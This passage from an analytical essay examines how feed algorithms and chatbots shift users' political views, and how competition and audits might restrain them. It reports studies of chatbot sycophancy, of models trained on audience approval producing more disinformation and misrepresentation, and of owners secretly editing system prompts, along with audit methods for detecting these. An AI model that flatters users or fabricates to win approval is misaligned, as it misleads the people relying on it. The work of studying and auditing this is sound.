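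If the slant is in the ranking, users who have never been on the algorithmic feed can avoid it by staying on a chronological feed, whether Musk ordered the slant or the model learned it. Few of the remedies discussed so far address both deliberate manipulation and unintended drift so directly.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X study, the main evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, this led to users seeing 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uvicil posts, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) from NYU's Center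 for Social Media and Politics. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Participants on the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time per day than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more for those who kept the algorithm. That is about a fifth less time, which gives a company a good reason to make the algorithm inconvenient to turn off.

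The X experiment suggests that Meta's null result may reflect the study's design, rather than show that feed algorithms have little effect on politics, as many people concluded. Meta's participants already had friends, pages and groups that they had collected over years of algorithmic feeds, and the researchers only switched the algorithm off. Switching it off had no effect on X either, so the two studies agree where they measured the same outcomes after the same change. Even switching the algorithm on didn't change partisanship or affective polarization on X.

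This reconciles the findings without proving that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's opinions, and perhaps it never did. To find out, someone would have to switch it on for people who hadn't used it, and they are hard to find. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists other explanations that the researchers proposed. Three months may have been too short, and people on chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic.

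The comparison group's feed also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some of them to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Using separate data, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, so the emergency changes may account for a good part of that gap. Some participants who kept the algorithmic feed were therefore using a version already adjusted to show less untrustworthy news, and Meta later withdrew those adjustments.

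### Re-ranking and adding sources

Re-ranking a feed can change affective polarization, even though switching the algorithm off did not. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to re-order the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight traits, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these traits down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

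After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also shifted while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, five alternative algorithms changed what participants saw on their desktop computers. Together they lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees. Two of the five had significant effects individually:

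- One re-ranked posts and comments, moving compassionate or well-reasoned ones up and insults and moral outrage down. It lowered polarization by 0.042 standard deviations.
- One added news on topics the user already followed, from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, until it made up as much as 15% of the feed. It lowered polarization by 0.044, though people didn't become better informed.

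Both approaches worked about equally well, but people who got the added news reported worse experiences on social media, while those who got the re-ranked feed didn't report significantly worse ones. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X, so the commercial cost of such changes may be small. The effects might be larger if a platform applied the changes to everyone, including on phones, because people would have less reason to write provocative posts.

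Reducing one-sided content is a weaker intervention. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the 2020 experiments, which cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for some of its 23,377 participants. Most of the replacements were politically neutral, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably. The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues' effects were about a third of that size, so the results don't conflict.

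These experiments mostly concern how people feel about the other party. Someone could feel warmer towards people who support the driving charge and still have drifted into opposing it.

### Whether opposing views backfire

Showing people the other side can sometimes harden their opinions, as critics object. Piccardi and colleagues note that some large field experiments with content from the opposing party lowered polarization and others raised it. The results may differ partly because such content ranges from careful arguments to insults. Stray and colleagues filled a feed with posts that challenged political stereotypes, such as ones showing liberals taking conservative positions. The feed didn't make people more polarized, but they reported worse experiences with it.

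Some content therefore risks hardening people's views, but that is a poor reason to reject variety in general. A news assistant that answered a furious driver with a column mocking motorists would probably do harm. A report on how a similar charge had affected commuters elsewhere would be safer. Sometimes a narrower remedy would be enough. For example, TikTok could break up a run of sad videos without showing anyone an opposing view. Isola expects the Commission's case against TikTok to matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

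### Diversity on the owner's terms

An owner who wants to steer users can satisfy many diversity rules. One common measure of variety is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of items in category *i*. If the assistant's six stories come from six different outlets, *H* is ln 6, or about 1.79, the highest possible value for six stories. If all six oppose the driving charge, entropy measured across viewpoints is zero. A regulator could require three stories on each side, but the owner could then choose the three sharpest critics and the three dullest supporters. Stray and colleagues used outside experts' ratings to choose their news outlets, and a rule would need something similar to constrain an owner.

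Re-ranking gives an owner even more freedom. Piccardi and colleagues' method worked about equally well in both directions, and 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. An owner could use the same method with a different scoring instruction, such as one that favours posts hostile to the charge.

The off switch is harder to use for steering users, because an owner can't easily slant chronological order. But the owner still decides which posts to remove, which accounts to suggest and which outlets supply the stories. Most people also stay on the default, and users who don't know about a slant have little reason to leave.

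All three remedies fit chatbots badly. A reader can skip the first story in a feed or sort the feed by date, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer, with no others to skip to or sort. The closest option to leaving personalization is turning off the chatbot's memory. That should reduce flattery somewhat, since models in Meta's tests agreed inappropriately more often when given a profile of the user. But a chatbot can still infer a user's politics from the wording of a question, as one trained by Williams and colleagues did, and an instruction in the system prompt applies to every user whether memory is on or off.

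A diversity rule could require chatbots to present several positions on contested questions. This would help with drift, because a chatbot that has learned to agree with drivers would have to mention residents' views too. It would do less against an owner who manipulates users deliberately, because the same system would choose and summarize the arguments for each side, and users would have to look elsewhere to find out what it had left out.

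## Whether competition restrains or worsens the influence

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has left out one side of an argument can ask another company's chatbot. If enough people do this, a company that slants its answers may lose customers without any regulator having to define manipulation. But companies also compete for attention and approval, and one that flatters its users might take customers from one that doesn't. Researchers have modelled both possibilities and reached different conclusions, largely because they made different assumptions about what companies want and what users reward.

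### A market of biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make a precise case for restraint. In their game, a user has to choose an action without knowing some fact about the world. Several AI providers know more, and each wants the user to act in a way that suits the provider. One version of the game goes like this:

1. Every provider commits to a way of answering, much as a company does when it trains and releases a model.
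2. The user compares the models and picks the most helpful one.
3. The user questions that model, draws correct conclusions from its answers and takes the best action in light of them.

Providers care only about what the user does, and gain nothing from being picked.

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. The main condition, called market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. There must be weights *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

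|Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. No single provider has to want what the user wants. In the researchers' example, a doctor consults diagnostic chatbots that belong to drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. A prescription that one company wins is one that its rivals lose. If all the relevant companies take part, these commercial interests cancel out and the average matches the doctor's interest in good treatment.

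Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider, one whose interests match the user's exactly. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing its answers alone. If the user is doing worse than with a perfectly aligned provider, any provider could win the user over by switching to the answers an aligned one would give. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their interests can't rise. That average stays within ε of the user's interest, so the user could gain at most 2ε from the switch.

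The same bound holds if the user consults every provider, as long as an aligned provider could have told the user enough to find the best action. Users who choose imperfectly get a weaker guarantee.

Consulting several biased advisers isn't enough if they ignore each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge earns 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence attorney prefers acquittals, and their interests add up to the judge's. Suppose each presents evidence as if the other weren't there. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney makes a guilty defendant look innocent half the time. The judge then averages 5/3 points, the same as for convicting everyone without listening. If the two sides responded to each other, the judge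 would average 2. A second chatbot may therefore help less than expected if its maker ignores what rival chatbots will reveal.

### Opposed slants and a shared bias

Suppose two companies offer news assistants. Company A's owner dislikes the driving charge and company B's owner supports it. Write *g* for the user's good and *b* for the slant, so that A wants *g* + *b* and B wants *g* − *b*. Equal weights give

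½(*g* + *b*) + ½(*g* − *b*) = *g*.

Here ε is zero, so in equilibrium the user does as well as with an unbiased company.

Now suppose both companies also make money from engagement, *e*. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the average becomes

*w*(*g* + *b* + *e*) + (1 − *w*)(*g* − *b* + *e*) = *g* + (2*w* − 1)*b* + *e*.

Setting *w* to ½ removes the slant, but no choice of *w* removes *e*. The numbers below are invented and describe a user who would benefit from the charge. The slant is worth 4 points if the user opposes the charge, and engagement is worth 5 if the user keeps checking for angry news.

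| What the user does | User's good | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the charge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opposes the charge | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Keeps checking for angry news | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average matches the user's good for supporting and opposing the charge, but it is 5 points too high for checking the news. Even the best choice of weights and constant leaves ε at 2.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the user ends up within 5 points of the best outcome. That rules out no outcome here, because the worst is only 3 points below the best.

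This doesn't prove that the user will do badly, because a perfectly rational user would never keep checking, whatever the companies wanted. But the gap matters for people who check the news more than they would like.

Competition can therefore cancel owners' opposing slants but not a bias that all the rivals share. Adding ten more companies that make money from engagement wouldn't help, but adding one with a different business model might. For example, a company that charges a flat subscription pays for computing every time a user comes back, so it might want *g* − 2*e*. If each of the three companies has a weight of one third, the average returns to *g*.

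Even for opposed slants, the result is limited because it assumes that companies commit to their answers. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that training a model is expensive. But an owner can rewrite a system prompt overnight, after users have compared the models. Users would have to keep comparing them, and a subtle edit might go unnoticed for a long time.

The game also assumes that providers can change what the user believes but not what the user wants. If an assistant turns someone who cares about clean air into someone who cares about cheap driving, *g* has changed, and the theorem gives no way to determine which version competition should protect. The theorem is therefore better suited to false beliefs than to preference drift.

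### Whether real models differ enough

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match people's preferences better than any single model. They gave one language model 100 differently worded personas and had each rate films. The best weighted mixture matched average human ratings with 71% less error than the best single persona, while an unweighted average did worse than that persona. On 1,000 moral scenarios, where another version of the model stood in for the user, the best weighted mixture reduced the error by 52%.

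In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem predicted. Adding just a second provider usually helped a lot.

Rewording a prompt produces varied errors, but rival companies might make the same errors as each other. The paper gives a formula for providers that all aim at the user's interest but err independently. With three possible actions and two possible sets of facts, about 275 such providers would be enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Far fewer companies make leading chatbots, and they aren't fully independent. Some developers train their models on answers from other companies' models, as the makers of the small open models in the sycophancy study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues did. This can spread flattery from one company's models to another's without any competitive pressure.

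### One model for everyone or one for each user

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users with different interests. If companies can tailor their answers to each user, and a version of market alignment holds for each user separately, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned provider. That comparison covers only information that all the companies in the mix have, so competition may not reveal a fact that only one of them knows.

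If each company has to offer everyone the same model, all users can end up with useless advice. Suppose two users would both benefit from learning some fact. Company 1 gains if the first user learns it but gains more if the second user doesn't. Company 2 has the opposite interests. With personalized models, company 1 can inform the first user and company 2 can inform the second, so both learn the fact. If each company offers only one model, telling one user means telling both, so neither company reveals the fact.

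This complicates the case against personalization. Restricting personalized feeds, as California has done for children, should weaken drift, but in this model a similar restriction on chatbots could weaken the pressure on companies to inform each user honestly. For feeds, I would put more weight on the first effect, because there is direct evidence of learning from behaviour, while the second effect has so far appeared only in a mathematical example.

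The researchers also checked the condition against American survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixing more models improved the match with each group's opinions. But some groups remained harder to match, and among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest. Competition among similar companies might therefore protect some users less than others.

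### Training models to win an audience

Competition could instead reward whatever wins people over, including falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

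For each item, an audience of 20 people with different biographies, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, commented on two messages and each chose one. El and Zou tried two ways of training the model on these responses. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it on the message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In the text-feedback method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

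After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons on social media, 53.0% in elections and 50.5% in sales. For Llama, the figures were 52.4%, 54.9% and 55.9%. The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content in the messages before and after this training.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
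| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The prompts included instructions to stay truthful, but most of the harms increased. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

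The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the commercial gain carried over from the simulation. This doesn't show that people would reward the falsehoods if they could check them. The simulated customers couldn't look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication.

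A more basic limitation is that the experiment never varied the amount of competition. A monopolist that trained its model on audience approval could get the same results. The study is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a model less honest, which is a form of drift, but it doesn't test whether having rivals makes companies optimize harder. That seems plausible for a company that is losing users, but a company with no rivals also earns more when people spend more time with its product.

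### Rivals for attention

Economic models of competing platforms give mixed answers. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), which offers some hope, models creators who can use tricks that raise engagement but make their content worse for users. Ranking by engagement can then leave users worse off than random recommendations would, which suggests that a platform ranking this way may lose users to a rival in the long run. Competition would then work against drift, but only if people left when the service stopped being good for them.

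*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a platform that switches to extremely addictive content. Its users stay longer on each visit but return less often. A competitor such as Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may give up so much profit by cutting them that people use it more than before. Most users would welcome fewer ads, but the first platform's change has also pushed Instagram to compete harder for their time.

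*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) shows that when providers compete, better prediction can make users worse off overall. In its model, people choose providers somewhat unreliably and some providers start with better reputations.

All of this depends on attention being scarce. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) points out that people with unlimited attention could join every platform they liked, so platforms wouldn't have to compete for them. Even with scarce attention, users in its model may keep moving between platforms without ever settling. The guarantees of Collina and colleagues would not cover that case, because they only describe markets that have reached an equilibrium.

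### What the chatbot market supplies

Some evidence suggests that rival chatbots share a bias towards agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. On this measure, flattery looks more like *e* than *b*. But the models differed in degree, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards contradiction in Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, so someone who wants a less agreeable adviser has some choice.

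The same study gives little evidence of a race towards more flattery. Flattery rose only slightly among models released since 2024, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then made their choice either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot favoured their leanings, yet it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. The choices probably converged because even a flattering chatbot mentions things people hadn't considered. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect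 in either direction.

A flaw that all companies share may therefore do less damage than it seems, at least in short conversations about decisions like these. The study didn't follow anyone for months or test whether their preferences drifted.

Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. This suggests that users don't always reward more flattery. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

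These results fit together if people like a fair amount of flattery but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level users like best. Competition would then discourage a company from flattering much more or much less than its rivals. If three companies each offered one of the styles in the other experiment and people chose in the same way, the flattering company would have more than half the market, and its rivals would have a good reason to copy it.

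The pressure may be stronger for companion apps, which people use for company more than for information. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that commercial incentives and engagement metrics may make sycophancy a lasting trait of these products.

Even users who dislike flattery may not leave, because they choose a product as a whole. Some people quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) tried to adjust ChatGPT's tone but felt that the settings made it less intelligent. A programmer who needs the best coding assistant might reasonably put up with its compliments. Users also have to notice a problem before they can leave because of it. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), wary users quickly spotted extreme sycophancy but could still be misled by milder forms.

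Political slant raises a similar difficulty, because the theorem assumes that users want good advice. Someone who already hates the driving charge may prefer company A's assistant because it agrees, while supporters of the charge prefer company B's. Competition then sorts the users but doesn't restrain either owner, since each can keep its slant and still have a loyal audience.

### Switching costs and portable data

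Leaving a chatbot can mean losing months of stored conversations and starting again with one that knows nothing about the user. Suppose this costs the user *s*, on the same scale as *u*. A rival's honest answers attract the user only if they are better by more than *s*. Adapting the proof for a user who picks one provider shows that the user can do worse than with an aligned provider by up to

max(*s*, 2ε).

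If ε is 0.05 and switching is free, the user can lose at most 0.1. If switching costs 0.3, the limit rises to 0.3, because the current provider can slant its answers by that much before the user has reason to leave.

Rules that let people take their chat history and settings to another company would reduce *s*. They should help most when one owner slants a service and rivals don't. They would do little about flattery that every service shares. They might even make it start sooner, because the transferred history would give a new chatbot, from the first day, the kind of user profile that increased flattery in Meta's tests.

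Interoperability could go further and let a user's own software choose from several platforms at once. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) breaks the effect on the user into two parts:

change in welfare = gain from wider choice − distortion from strategic reports.

The distortion arises because each platform reports how good its own items are. Suppose the best story on the user's usual platform is worth 6 and another platform has one worth 8. Choosing the better story would gain the user 2 points. But if a third platform exaggerates the value of a story worth 4 and the software picks it, the distortion is 8 − 4 = 4, and the user is 2 points worse off than on the usual platform. The paper uses feedback from what people consume to limit this loss. For the news assistant, that feedback would need to measure more than clicks, or the software would learn to favor whichever platform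 had the angriest stories.

### Letting someone else rank the feed

A platform could also let outside companies rank its posts and let users choose which company's ranking they see. Users could then avoid the owner's slant without leaving the platform their friends use. The owner would still decide which posts to remove, and could secretly fund several rankers that look independent.

Whether this helps with drift depends on how the rankers make money. If they all earn a share of advertising revenue, they all gain from engagement, and their objectives again share the term *e*. A charity or a subscription service might instead run a ranker that aims at what is good for the user. One such ranker would satisfy the market alignment condition by itself, because the average could put all its weight on that ranker. In the theorem, the user would then find and choose it, but in practice people would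 have to prefer it to a more gripping feed, or the platform would have to make it the default.

Some evidence suggests a better ranking could keep its users. In the trial by Stray, Baker and colleagues, people with the re-ranked feed didn't report significantly worse experiences. But the researchers assigned them to that feed, so the trial doesn't show how many would have chosen it.

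## Audits that test behaviour and trace its cause

People can leave a slanted or flattering service only if they notice the problem, and many slants are too slight for one user to notice. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, or track what two groups of people believe over six months, without first deciding whether anyone planned the influence. For example, a test can detect that the news assistant's answers have turned against the driving charge, whether the owner edited the prompt or training on ratings caused the change.

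Finding the cause is a separate task and needs different evidence.

| What the auditor examines | Deliberate steering | Emergent drift | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as answers and rankings | Slant | Slant and sycophancy | The cause, and whether users changed |
| Effects on users over time | Whether the slant moved anyone | Changes in users even if each output looks harmless | Which part of the system caused the change |
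| Internal records, such as prompt edits, reward signals, test results and launch decisions | Who wrote an instruction, and when | Which signal or decision let the behaviour through | Anything that nobody wrote down |

### Comparing versions of a chatbot

New York Times reporters tested Grok on 41 questions and varied its system prompt, so their audit of its outputs also gave some evidence about the cause of its behaviour. By 11 July 2025, about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved left, while others had moved right, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single average would have hidden some of the movement in both directions.

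Averages can also hide differences between users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, a 10 meant the strongest support for legal access.

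Timoneda also compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. On abortion, where a score of 5 is neutral, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 when it took a position with strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same kind of user, while still accommodating conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the two versions' averages on abortion are 5.10 and 4.72, which barely show the change. The February conversations weren't preregistered and only one AI judge scored this comparison, but the difference is large. Timoneda says the data show that Grok changed but don't show why.

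Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a cheaper alarm that could run all the time. It works like this:

1. Send the chatbot a fixed set of open-ended questions on two dates, several times each.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each date.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers between the dates many times and measure the similarity again. If the real averages are less alike than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, flag a change.

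They tried this on four models by secretly giving some of them religious or conspiracist prompts. Across all the experiments, the test caught 444 of 454 altered prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompts told the model not to mention its beliefs, and the questions were about politics in general. The researchers wrote the altered prompts themselves, including the one for Grok 4, so an owner who wanted to avoid detection might write one that is harder to detect.

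The method needs only the chatbot's answers, so in principle it could also detect drift from retraining, though Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt changes. Its main weakness is oversensitivity. Even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it, so an auditor would need a second test to see whether the chatbot's politics had changed. The method also compares a chatbot only with its own past, so one that was slanted from the start would pass.

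### The same slant for everyone, or a different one for each user

The pattern of a slant offers a clue to its origin. Suppose *u* is the user's position on the driving charge, from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour), and *s* is how favourable the answer is. An auditor can fit the line

*s* = *a* + *bu*,

where *a* is the slant that everyone gets and *b* is how much the chatbot mirrors each user. An owner who adds "quote critics first" to the prompt should lower *a*. Training on approval should raise *b*, because each user rates agreement highly.

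Among the answers that took a position in Timoneda's abortion test, the mirroring slope ranged from 0.30 points per step for Claude to 1.53 for DeepSeek. Grok leaned against Catalan independence whoever was asking, and an audit that tested only for unequal treatment would miss this.

The clue isn't proof of a cause. An owner could instruct a chatbot to mirror people, and training can give it a uniform lean that nobody chose. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire, and it seems unlikely that so many developers intended that. Grok's pattern on abortion doesn't fit the straight line, because it accommodated only one side.

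Timoneda's control question was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Every chatbot adapted to the user on this, including those that held back on politics. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is the developer's choice, not a missing ability. The test does show that the chatbots have the ability, but "choice" may be too strong, since Timoneda also says that outsiders usually can't tell whether training or a later rule produced the behaviour.

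There is no agreed neutral value for *a*, either. Timoneda mentions another study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. An auditor of the news assistant could compare its answers with last year's, with the balance of expert opinion or with a poll of residents, and might reach a different verdict each time. On climate change, auditors can judge answers against the evidence. Five of the six chatbots stayed close to the scientific consensus when they answered sceptics, while Grok's score fell from 9.64 when users stated no identity to 6.78 when they were strong sceptics.

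### Scoring sycophancy

Sycophancy tests differ in what they measure, and Yang and colleagues used three of them. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) includes debates with no correct answer, and records how many turns the model holds out and how often it changes sides. *SPINE* (2026) bases each challenge on the model's last reply and keeps up the pressure for up to 25 turns, since a model that holds out for five might give in later. *FIGS* (2026) is designed to avoid penalizing empathy, which a crude test could count as flattery.

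How sycophantic a model appears can depend on the test. Bhalla and Gligorić use a scale where 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.52 when judging personal conflicts from Reddit and 1.35 when picking the better of two answers, so it was roughly 3 times and 22 times as likely to give an answer when the user leaned towards it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic about the personal conflicts but leaned slightly against the user's view on debate questions. Companies that choose their own benchmark can therefore pick one that makes their model look good.

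Many of these tests also use an AI judge, which Bhalla and Gligorić warn can itself be inaccurate or sycophantic. Their own score doesn't need a judge or a correct answer. But a low score doesn't mean the answers are good, since a chatbot that told everyone the charge was a plot against motorists would score zero.

### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose half of the assistant's answers about the charge used to be critical, and an auditor wants to know whether a new version is more critical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d*, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

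*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

independent conversations with each version. Here *p* is the starting share, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a shift from 50% to 55%, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.05, so *n* is about 1,570. For a shift from 50% to 51%, *d* is five times smaller, so *n* is 25 times larger, or about 39,000.

Automated conversations are cheap enough that a well-funded auditor could run even the larger number. An auditor can still detect large changes with a small sample. With 50 conversations per group, as Timoneda had for each identity, a yes-or-no measure would have to move by nearly 30 percentage points for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting the change.

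Several things push the numbers up:

- **Refusals.** If the chatbot takes a position in only a quarter of conversations, and the auditor is studying those positions, 1,570 usable answers require about 6,280 conversations.
- **Repeated questions.** Asking each of 41 questions 39 times gives 1,599 conversations, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.3, those conversations are worth only about 130 independent ones for estimating the chatbot's politics in general. Putting the same questions to both versions recovers some of the lost precision.
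- **Many tests.** An auditor who checks 20 unrelated topics every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week, even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among the topics fixes this but raises 1,570 to about 3,000.

An auditor should also keep the first version's answers and compare the latest version's answers with them, because small changes can add up, as with the news company's 12 updates.

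### Test accounts on recommenders

A recommender shows each account something different, so auditors often create automated accounts, called sock puppets, that follow a script. They can then infer how the system works from its responses without seeing its code, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes. They can instead recruit real people, whose behaviour is more realistic but harder to control.

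*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) shows the work involved. The researchers created 25 accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25 and trained them on left- or right-leaning channels of similar popularity. They then checked about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had picked up the intended leaning. They retrained accounts that failed this check and dropped those that failed again. This is a sensible way to study what TikTok shows people whose politics it has recognized, but researchers can't use the remaining accounts to measure how often TikTok recognizes a user's politics. Auditors also have to avoid looking like bots. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers routed their accounts through 100 American internet addresses and tested them against bot detectors first.

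Auditors need to compare a test account with another account. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions a 2024 audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, in which accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks than accounts that accepted them. An auditor who had watched only the accounts that accepted suggestions might have blamed the recommender for any homogeneity in their networks.

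Sock puppet accounts can detect an owner who promotes one side to everybody, and a ranking model that shows angry posts to the people who click on them. But the accounts have no opinions to change, so they can't show that people's views have drifted. They also can't establish whether a safeguard is good enough. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, points out that a button can have a detectable effect that still falls short of what users expect.

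### Panels and holdouts

Auditors have to survey users to find out whether they changed. In a user panel, the same people answer survey questions at intervals and may share records of what they saw. A panel could show that readers of furious stories became more hostile to the charge, but hostile people also seek out furious stories. Random assignment separates the effect of the stories from the effect of people's choices. A company can keep a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, on an old version and compare its opinions with everyone else's.

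A before-and-after panel also reduces the number of users a holdout needs. In the earlier example, detecting a 3-point shift took about 4,400 users in each group. If people's January and June answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the January answers removes 64% of the variation in the June answers, so about 1,600 users per group would be enough.

A holdout can measure the effect of steering as well as drift, even when every story is true. But it measures only the difference between two versions, so if the old version already flattered people, both groups could drift together and the comparison wouldn't show the drift. Outsiders usually can't create a holdout, but they can sometimes vary what people see, as in the experiment that paid users to change their X feed.

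### Finding the cause

With enough access, an auditor can replace one component at a time. Suppose the news company changed both its prompt and its model in the spring, and an auditor tests all four combinations of old and new prompt and model. These invented figures are the shares of answers that criticised the charge.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% |
| New model | 53% | 64% |

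The new prompt alone adds 8 points and the new model alone adds 3. Together they add 14, so the other 3 points come from the combination, perhaps because a more agreeable model follows the slanted prompt more closely. An audit that examined only the outputs would find the 14-point increase but wouldn't show whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model.

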